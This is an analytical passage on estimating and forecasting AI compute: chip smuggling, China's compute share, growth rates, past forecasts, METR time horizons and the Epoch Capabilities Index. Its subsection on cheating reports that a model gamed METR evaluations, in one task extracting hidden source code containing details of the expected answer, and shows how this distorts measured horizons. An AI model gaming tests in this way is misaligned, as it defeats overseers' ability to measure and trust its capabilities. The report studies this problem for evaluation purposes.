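Customs records are a more independent source, because traders and officials file them whether or not anyone is investigating. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of trade in 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the value per H100e that it uses for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of its estimate for all smuggling.

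A gap in trade records doesn't prove smuggling, though. For example, Malaysia could record a shipment as going to Singapore while China records it as coming from Malaysia. Even if the whole gap is smuggling, adding the 180,000 to Epoch AI's total could count some chips twice, because the gap may include chips from the cases already on Epoch AI's list.

Customs categories are also too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas. And legal imports into a third country can be hard to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing hardware on to China, and Malaysia could have been doing both.

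### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 14%

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ almost threefold, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5%. It counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI's estimate based on customs data is about 10%. It covers compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including China's own chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of a world stock of 20 million.

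ChinaTalk's components show how to get from one share to the next:

| Chips counted | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

With Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggling, the third row rises to about 2 million, or 10%. This matches the customs-based share, but it doesn't show that customs records include all the smuggled chips. They could include some, since chips that left another country illegally may still appear in China's import records.

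The 10% share covers the hardware inside China, and the 14% share covers what Chinese companies can use. The share also depends on the estimate of the world total. Dividing 2.8 million by the 15 million that Epoch AI first announced would give 19%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that China has about 15% of the computing power in a dataset of large AI clusters, counted by location. The closeness of this figure to ChinaTalk's 14% is a coincidence. Foreign customers may rent some of the clusters in China, and Chinese customers may also use rented clusters abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters but treats them as a lower bound, because so little information about these clusters is public.

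Even a correct total can be misleading about what China can do. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* restates the newsletter's estimate as 2.5 to 2.8 million and warns that a single figure is incomplete. The total adds H20s, which suit inference, to smuggled Blackwells, which Chinese labs need for training.

### The Chinese government's figure

China's National Data Administration says the country had 1,590 EFLOP/s of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025 (an EFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second). *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), repeats the figure but doesn't specify whether it refers to 16-bit or 8-bit operations. It would equal about 1.6 million H100e if 16-bit, and half that if 8-bit.

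Gao (2026) covered the administration's full report in a Chinese-language article for the state news agency Xinhua, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, and labelled the figure FP16, a 16-bit number format. The higher value is therefore correct, provided that every facility reported its speed in that format.

The official figure of 1.6 million H100e is close to outside estimates of the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's components add up to 1.36 million without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. This agreement is better evidence than the match between ChinaTalk's two totals, because the government presumably counts data centres instead of chip sales. But the official figure lies between the two sums, so it is weak evidence about smuggling. It is also unclear whether the government counts smuggled chips.

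Earlier official figures are much harder to reconcile. The industry ministry, MIIT, put intelligent computing power at 90 EFLOP/s at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Gu (2025) reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur put it at 725 EFLOP/s for the same year. The lower figure fits MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which aimed for more than 300 EFLOP/s of computing power by 2025, 35% of it intelligent, or about 105 EFLOP/s. Going from 90 to 1,590 EFLOP/s in one year would be an almost 18-fold increase, far more than any estimate of China's chip supply allows. The two official figures must be in different number formats or measure different things.

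South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's AI figure with its computing power in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Much of the difference comes from the units, because the Top500 measures computing power in a format that makes each calculation more demanding.

Growth is uncertain even within the 16-bit figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOP/s for June 2025, so the official total doubled over the next six months. The increase equals about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling total about 1 million H100e for all of 2025, and legal imports had mostly stopped by the summer, so some of the increase probably came from counting facilities that earlier totals had missed.

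The government doesn't appear to monitor all of this capacity directly. Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025) reports that its national platform could monitor 857 EFLOP/s at the end of December 2025, which is 54% of the total it later published for that date. The official total had reached 1,882 EFLOP/s by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). If those are also 16-bit operations, China added about 295,000 H100e in three months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 220,000 H100e in an average quarter of 2026, so the other 75,000 would have to come from other suppliers, chips made earlier or wider coverage in the official count.

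## Which past period to extrapolate, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters who agree on how many AI chips exist today can still disagree widely about 2028, because each has to choose a past period and assume that its growth rate will continue. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. In October it put growth at 2.5x a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months, after roughly 6x in 2023.

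The two rates sound similar, but over three years they lead to very different forecasts:

3.3³ ≈ 36  2.5³ ≈ 16

Companies sold a little over 10 million H100e in 2025. In 2028 they would sell about 360 million at the January rate and about 160 million at the October rate, a difference of a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI's usual interval for a chip count is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and its total for Nvidia came within 7% of the company's own figures. After about 18 months, the choice of growth rate affects the forecast more than an error of a factor of 1.5 in today's count.

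### Why the rate fell

Epoch AI changed the period between its two readings, but it also had about nine more months of sales data and had revised some older figures. Fitting lines to different parts of the data table from January helps to separate these causes:

| Data | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All companies, spring 2022 to autumn 2025 | 3.9x |
| The same, plus the unfinished last quarter of 2025 | 3.4x |
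| Nvidia and Google only, spring 2022 to autumn 2025 | 3.6x |
| All companies, start of 2024 to autumn 2025 | 2.7x |
| Nvidia and Google only, start of 2024 to autumn 2025 | 2.9x |
| Epoch AI's October reading, from 2024 | 2.5x |

Most of the change comes from the choice of period. The January data already gave 2.7x if the period started in 2024, so new and revised data together account only for the drop from 2.7x to 2.5x.

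The 3.3x figure also appears too low for the period it described, since the complete quarters in the table give 3.9x. The last quarter of 2025 includes Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October, so it looks like a sharp drop, and including it lowers the rate to 3.4x. This probably explains the 3.3x figure, but Epoch AI doesn't specify whether it included that quarter, and it updated the table after publishing the figure.

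Another distortion raises the long-run rate. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so sales appear to jump when they are added. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production at the time, but in its table they make up 25% of the first quarter of 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth slows less, from 3.6x to 2.9x.

The best-known revision barely changed the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI had overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 79%, but Trainium2 made up about a tenth of computing power sold in both early 2024 and late 2025. Cutting the count by the same proportion in every quarter leaves growth between those dates at 2.6x a year. As with training runs, a constant percentage error changes the estimated total but not its growth rate.

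An earlier Epoch AI study of Nvidia's chips supports the same point more systematically. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's working AI chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. When it varied its assumptions about how fast prices fall, how long chips take to install and how long they last, the estimated total ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but annual growth ranged only from 2.1x to 2.4x.

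### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

The January reading describes its 3.3x as growth in total available computing capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the line to quarterly sales. Sales and stock grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a while, and in 2023 it wasn't. Sales of computing power rose about sixfold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, while the earlier Nvidia study estimates that the working stock grew only 1.7x over the same year, from about 8.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the stock at the end of 2023 was still chips from before the H100.

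The stock then grew faster. It grew 2.7x in 2024 on the same study's figures, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed compute tripled in 2025, even though new installations were only 2.7x those of 2024. A forecaster who looked only at the stock would have seen growth accelerating while sales growth was slowing.

Measured growth also depends on the unit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity measured in H100e had grown 2.6x in a year, while capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6x. The higher figure accounts for memory speed and the connections between chips, which H100e omits. This makes it more useful for forecasting how much work AI agents can do, but it is the wrong figure for forecasting a training run.

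### Choosing a period

The case for starting in 2024 is that 2023 was unusual. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out, companies rushed to buy chips, and Nvidia had a much faster chip to sell them. Sales started low enough to grow sixfold with little new manufacturing capacity by today's standards, which can't happen again from a base of 10 million H100e a year.

The argument for extrapolating from a longer period is that growth over a short one depends mostly on when new chips were released. Growth in computing power is growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar, and both have been uneven. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improved 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it improved only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Extrapolated for three years, the 6%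 rate gives a total gain of 19%, while doubling each year gives 700%.

Spending followed almost the opposite pattern. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, so it grew 3.4x and then 2.6x. In the first three quarters of the following year it was $111 billion, an annual rate of $148 billion, or 1.4x the previous year's total. Blackwell therefore kept computing power growing quickly while revenue growth slowed. Anyone who extrapolates the 2.5x assumes either that the next chips will bring a similar improvement or that spending will speed up.

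This also makes the latest quarters hard to interpret. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing within the period since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next one, Rubin, by July 2026. In the other direction, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter of 2026. Nobody expects that pace to last a year, which would mean 16-fold growth.

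Longer records support a rate close to the October reading. The Nvidia study found growth of 2.3x a year from 2019 to 2024, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5x a year. Each year these supercomputers used 1.6x as many chips, and the chips were 1.6x as fast. The two studies aren't independent, because the Nvidia study used data on AI clusters to work out which chips the company had sold. Those data cover only about a fifth of capacity.

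A rate of about 2.5x is therefore the better starting point for the next few years. But Epoch AI's January interval of 2.7x to 4.1x didn't contain the rate it published in October. The interval covered only the uncertainty in fitting a line to 2022–2025, so forecasters have to account separately for the possibility that growth will change after the period they fit.

### Forecasts of training compute

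OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) is probably the best-known forecast from a fitted line. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of prominent AI systems since 2012 and found that compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5x a year. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They didn't claim that this growth would continue for long, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would soon stop.

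Growth of 11.5x a year had more or less stopped already. AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the largest training run had kept growing at that rate from there, it would have reached about 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, around 300 times less.

The error came from assuming that the conditions of 2012 to 2017 would persist. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming cards, so researchers could increase compute enormously by moving into data centres, but only once. The fitted line also ended at AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run. An outsider's estimate of that run's compute might be wrong by a factor of two or three, but this would change the slope only modestly, so bad data can't explain an error of that size. Epoch AI's longer fit, from 2010 to 2024, gave only 5.3x a year.

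Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, asked in January 2022 how much longer compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months. They extended the trend and checked it against three limits: the cost of the largest run, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of splitting one model across very many chips. Cost alone would be enough to end the trend. If compute grows 11.5x a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.4x, the largest run costs about 8 times more each year. At that rate, a $3 million run in 2017 would be followed by one costing about $100 billion in 2022 and, a few years later, by one costing more than US GDP. They concluded that the trend could last only a few more years and that the slowdown might already have begun.

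They were right about the 3.4-month doubling. But many readers would have taken the argument to mean that developers would soon have to rely on better algorithms instead of much more compute, and that prediction fared badly. Google's PaLM, published three months later, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 200 times as much in July 2025, which is growth of 5.1x a year. The arithmetic was sound, and so were the data for this purpose, but the inference was weak because showing that growth of 11.5x a year is unaffordable doesn't show that growth of 5x is.

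In August 2024, Epoch AI tried to avoid both mistakes. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* started from growth of 4x a year and examined whether electricity, chips, training data or the time signals take to travel between chips would stop that growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits.

The forecast has another four years to run, but it looks accurate so far. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, matching Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers have not disclosed a larger run since. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would now require growth of only about 3x a year from Grok 4.

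The study may have underestimated chip supply. It projected that packaging and memory would allow about 100 million H100e for training in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the world's total stock will pass 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. Most of that stock will be used for things other than training, but the middle of the study's range now looks low.

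### AI 2027's chip forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its capability forecasts attracted most of the attention, but it also came with a compute forecast that is easier to check. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* builds up supply from its parts. It projects how much chip area the factories will produce, measured in H100-sized chips, and multiplies that by how much better each unit of area becomes. For 2027 the calculation is:

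25 million × 2.4 = 60 million H100e

For the improvement in chips, it extrapolates Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x a year and checks the result against the announced performance of upcoming products. Here is the resulting stock beside Epoch AI's current estimate and a projection from it at 2.5x a year:

| End of year | AI 2027, H100e | Epoch AI's figures, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
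| 2026 | 40 million | 45 million, projected |
| 2027 | 100 million | 107 million, projected |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 was within about 10% of Epoch AI's estimate. The forecast was made only nine months ahead, but it also correctly implied that output would grow much less than the 3.3x that Epoch AI reported the following January. In AI 2027, output grows 2.3x in 2026 and 2.4x in 2027.

The forecast did worse on electricity than on chips. It predicted that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak demand, which is about 30 gigawatts. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts the power needed by all chips sold, including those not yet installed. But the forecast's assumption of 750 watts per H100e was also too low. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts including its share of the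 server, and even a Blackwell needs over 800 watts per H100e.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable quantities overall had moved at about two-thirds of the pace in the scenario. Many of those quantities are things like test scores, so the grade doesn't conflict with the forecast's good result on chips.

### Physical limits

A trend line doesn't explain why growth should continue. Forecasters can instead find the input in shortest supply and calculate how many chips it allows, as analysts do with Huawei's memory supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip output in 2025, rather than the supply of processor dies. A forecaster for that year would therefore have benefited from checking how much packaging equipment TSMC was installing.

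Suppose that next year's packaging lines can handle 12 million chips like the Blackwell, and that memory makers can deliver 80 million stacks. (Both numbers are invented.) Each chip needs eight stacks:

80 million ÷ 8 = 10 million chips ≈ 25 million H100e

Memory is the tighter limit here. The forecaster can then check whether anyone could switch the chips on. Each needs about 2,090 watts including its share of the server, and a site needs about 1.3 times that in total:

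10 million × 2,090 watts × 1.3 ≈ 27 gigawatts

If data centres could connect only 20 gigawatts of new power that year, they could run about 7.4 million of the chips, and the rest would sit in warehouses. A forecast of working compute based on an accurate sales forecast could then be a third too high.

Chip supply can also be used to check forecasts of electricity demand. American utilities forecast very high demand from data centres, partly because developers ask several utilities to supply power for a single project. In 2025 London Economics International, a consultancy, found that American data centres would need about 90% of the world's new AI chips to 2030 to use as much power as the utilities forecast. It put the American share of the market at less than half, and concluded that the forecasts were too high.

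Comparing utilities' forecasts with chip supply is useful, but the result depends on the chip figures. Customs records suggest that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which makes 90% look less absurd. The total supply matters even more. The roughly 25 million H100e that companies may sell in 2026 alone would need about 27 gigawatts if they were all Blackwells. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, a utility's forecast that looks impossible under slow supply growth may look quite modest. Double-counted projects are still a good reason to distrust the utilities' totals, and a better one than a chip shortage.

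One customer can also grow only so fast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Nebraska to 300,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana by the following June. That is 3.3x a year, faster than the 2.5x growth in chip sales, so the largest site takes up a growing share of the world's new chips. That share has plenty of room to grow, because Colossus 2, at a little over 1 million H100e, would account for about 5% of sales in 2026. The single-site record for power is growing more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI, because new chips do more work per watt.

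The leading developers as a group have less room to grow faster than the world's total compute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory used about 5.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's total grew 2.5x, they would need all of it in about two years. Epoch AI argues that their growth will then have to slow to the pace of chip production unless production accelerates. It thinks accelerating production would be hard because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

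Epoch AI gives another reason to expect slower growth, which would apply even without shortages. Companies increase compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see how each model turns out before paying for the next step. Steps took little time when companies could rent chips. Now they have to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and later steps will require new data centres and chip factories. A tenfold step every 18 months is growth of 4.6x a year. If each step takes two years, growth falls to 3.2x, and if it takes three, to 2.2x. The argument seems right that growth will slow, though companies can start building before they know how the last model performed, and they are doing a lot of this now.

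Forecasts based on limits typically go wrong because companies find ways around the limits. Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, and data centre owners who can't get a grid connection install gas turbines. Limits are most informative over the next year or two, because the factories and power stations that will matter in that period are already under construction. Over five years, limits mainly indicate what companies will spend money trying to fix.

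### Announced spending

A company's spending plans are better treated as evidence of what it wants now than as a forecast of how many chips it will buy. Amazon's Indiana site, for example, probably ended 2025 well short of the million chips the company had planned.

Larger plans usually have a smaller share under construction. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted to an online forum, projected that the project's site in Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. At the forecast's price of about $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, including the building, these would cost roughly $25 billion, or 5% of the announced investment. The chips at Abilene are a sound basis for a 2026 forecast, but the other 95% of the investment depends on revenue,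 lenders and how the next few models turn out.

Converting dollars into chips adds a further error. At the same rack price, about $22,000 per H100e, $1 trillion would buy 45 million H100e, but 2026 sales are on track for about 25 million. Companies pay for land, buildings and power equipment well before the chips arrive, and some of this year's spending is for chips that will count in next year's sales. A forecaster who divides a capital budget by the price of a chip will therefore tend to predict too many chips too early.

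Budgets also can't outgrow income forever. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. They can continue by borrowing or selling shares, but only if lenders and investors share their optimism.

*Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of a frontier training system is growing about 3.55x a year, while computing power per dollar improves about 1.4x, so spending must be growing about 2.5x a year. If companies stopped increasing their spending, growth would fall to 1.4x, and a scale-up that now takes one year would take almost four. The forecast puts the slowdown after 2028. That date is debatable because it depends on how much money AI earns by then, but the method usefully separates growth due to better technology from growth due to higher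 spending.

### Questions settled by one organisation's estimate

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities and score them once the answer is known. For AI compute, the true figure often never becomes known, so question writers may name an organisation whose estimate will count as the answer. Epoch AI is the natural choice because it publishes its data and methods. But forecasters are then predicting Epoch AI's estimate, which may differ from the true figure.

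Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on when the question closes, because Epoch AI's estimates change. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but by the end of March the estimate was 1.4 million. A forecast of 1.4 million made in 2025 would have been badly wrong if the question closed in January and exactly right if it closed at the end of March. Similarly, a question about whether computing capacity would be doubling in under eight months would resolve as yes on Epoch AI's January estimate and no on its October estimate, mostly because Epoch AI had changed the starting year.

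Even without revisions, error in the estimate limits how confident a forecaster should be. Suppose the true number of chips is 20% above the question's threshold, and the estimate has Epoch AI's usual 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way. The estimate will then fall below the threshold about 23% of the time. A forecaster who knew the true number should therefore give only a 77% probability that the estimate will be above the threshold, and would score worse than someone who knew nothing about chips but correctly guessed Epoch AI's answer.

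Missing data cause a more one-sided problem. If a question asks whether any developer will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 and depends on Epoch AI's list of known runs, it can resolve "no" even though a developer has secretly trained one. Forecasters should lower their probabilities to allow for this secrecy, so anyone who reads those probabilities as forecasts of actual training runs will underestimate how large the runs are.

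A forecast can also look more accurate than it is when the data used to grade it shares its errors. AI 2027 used Epoch AI's trend for chip improvement, and the obvious way to grade it is against Epoch AI's count of chips. If Epoch AI overrated new chips in both, the errors would match and the forecast would appear accurate.

Question writers can avoid some of this by stating the unit, the period and the date of the estimate that will count, and by waiting several months for corrections before resolving the question. They can cancel a question if the threshold falls well inside the estimator's own uncertainty interval. Better still, they can ask about a figure a company must publish, such as Nvidia's compute revenue or the number of chips in Cambricon's annual report. Such a question is less interesting than one about the size of the largest training run, but the published figure can settle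 it.

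## How disputed data affect forecasts of AI capability

Most people who forecast compute want to know what AI models will be able to do. One way to predict this is to measure how well models perform tasks and extend the trend, which doesn't require counting chips. The other is to forecast compute and convert it into performance. This second method relies on disputed data about chips and training runs, and the conversion is also disputed.

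### METR's time horizon

The best-known performance trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually needs much less time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

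METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half. The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

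Because the curve has to fit every task, small choices in the analysis can change the horizon. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its code, which had penalised large values of β. The penalty made every curve too flat and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR also tried other reasonable treatments of the same data. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026:

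| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is odd because it gives the model a better record but a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which lengthens the estimated horizon. The last row depends on a few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

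These changes all lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably somewhat too high. The lower estimates are still well inside the confidence interval, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and without harder ones METR can't tell where the model would start to fail. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

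### How cheating changes the result

METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
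|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That reasoning is sensible for judging whether the model is dangerous, but a forecaster can't use METR's conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR partly assumed that it had.

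### Doubling times from different starting dates

In its *Time Horizon 1.1* release of January 2026, METR fitted the trend from several starting dates. The last two columns below extend each doubling time from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours):

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
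|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The starting date usually matters most in this kind of forecast. Changing it moves the one-month milestone by 13 months and the one-year milestone by more than two years, while replacing the 12-hour horizon with 7 hours 11 minutes moves either date by only two to five months. The March correction came after these fits, but even if it lowered the latest horizons by the full 20% and left those of early 2024 unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 93.

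Cheating is an exception. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the fastest rate, so it affects the forecast for the one-month milestone as much as the starting date does. It shifts the date of every milestone by the same amount, so it matters relatively less for more distant ones.

A good argument for starting the trend in 2024 is that reasoning models brought a new way of training, so the slower years before them may be a poor guide to future growth. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, at about the time these models appeared. But the fast trend rests on a few recent models whose horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months, though one of the original study's main authors warned in the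 same post that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. Much of that increase fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a trend that includes it probably overstates how quickly the models' underlying ability was improving at the time.

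All of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks without such answers may not have accelerated in the same way, because reinforcement learning is harder to use on them. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

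Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would imply. Four months of one company's data can't establish a long-run rate, but they are a good reason not to apply a doubling time for self-contained coding tasks to research as a whole.

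### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human working times. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and an S-shaped curve connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

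The method finds the values that most closely reproduce all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a bad estimate of training compute can't distort the index.

Errors in benchmarks can distort estimates of capability, especially near the top of the curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 160 would score 88%, and one with an ECI of 170 would score 98%. If the answer key is wrong for a few percent of the questions, the benchmark can hardly separate a very strong model from one several ECI points behind it.

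Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before, which puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. Over three years the two rates give gains of 45 and 24 points, so here too the choice of starting date for the trend matters most. The uncertainty about any one model's score is much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had an ECI of 154 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to between five and six months of progress at the recent rate.

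On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and uses the benchmark scores to narrow all the ranges together. Epoch AI says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and makes it possible to compare AI models directly.

Direct comparison is useful because separate intervals can exaggerate doubt about which model is better. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. If each had an interval as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, about 7 points, the two intervals would overlap for roughly 70% of their width. But if both models took the same benchmarks, an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty would raise or lower both scores and leave the gap much the same. A joint statistical model can account for this and estimate the probability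 that Astra is really ahead. The new method adds no evidence about the models, though. Forecasters also shouldn't join scores from before and after the revision into one series, since part of any jump could come from the change of method.

A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good performance at a job. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores.

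### Models that outsiders can't see

Public scores leave out the models that developers keep to themselves, which can hide a change in the trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

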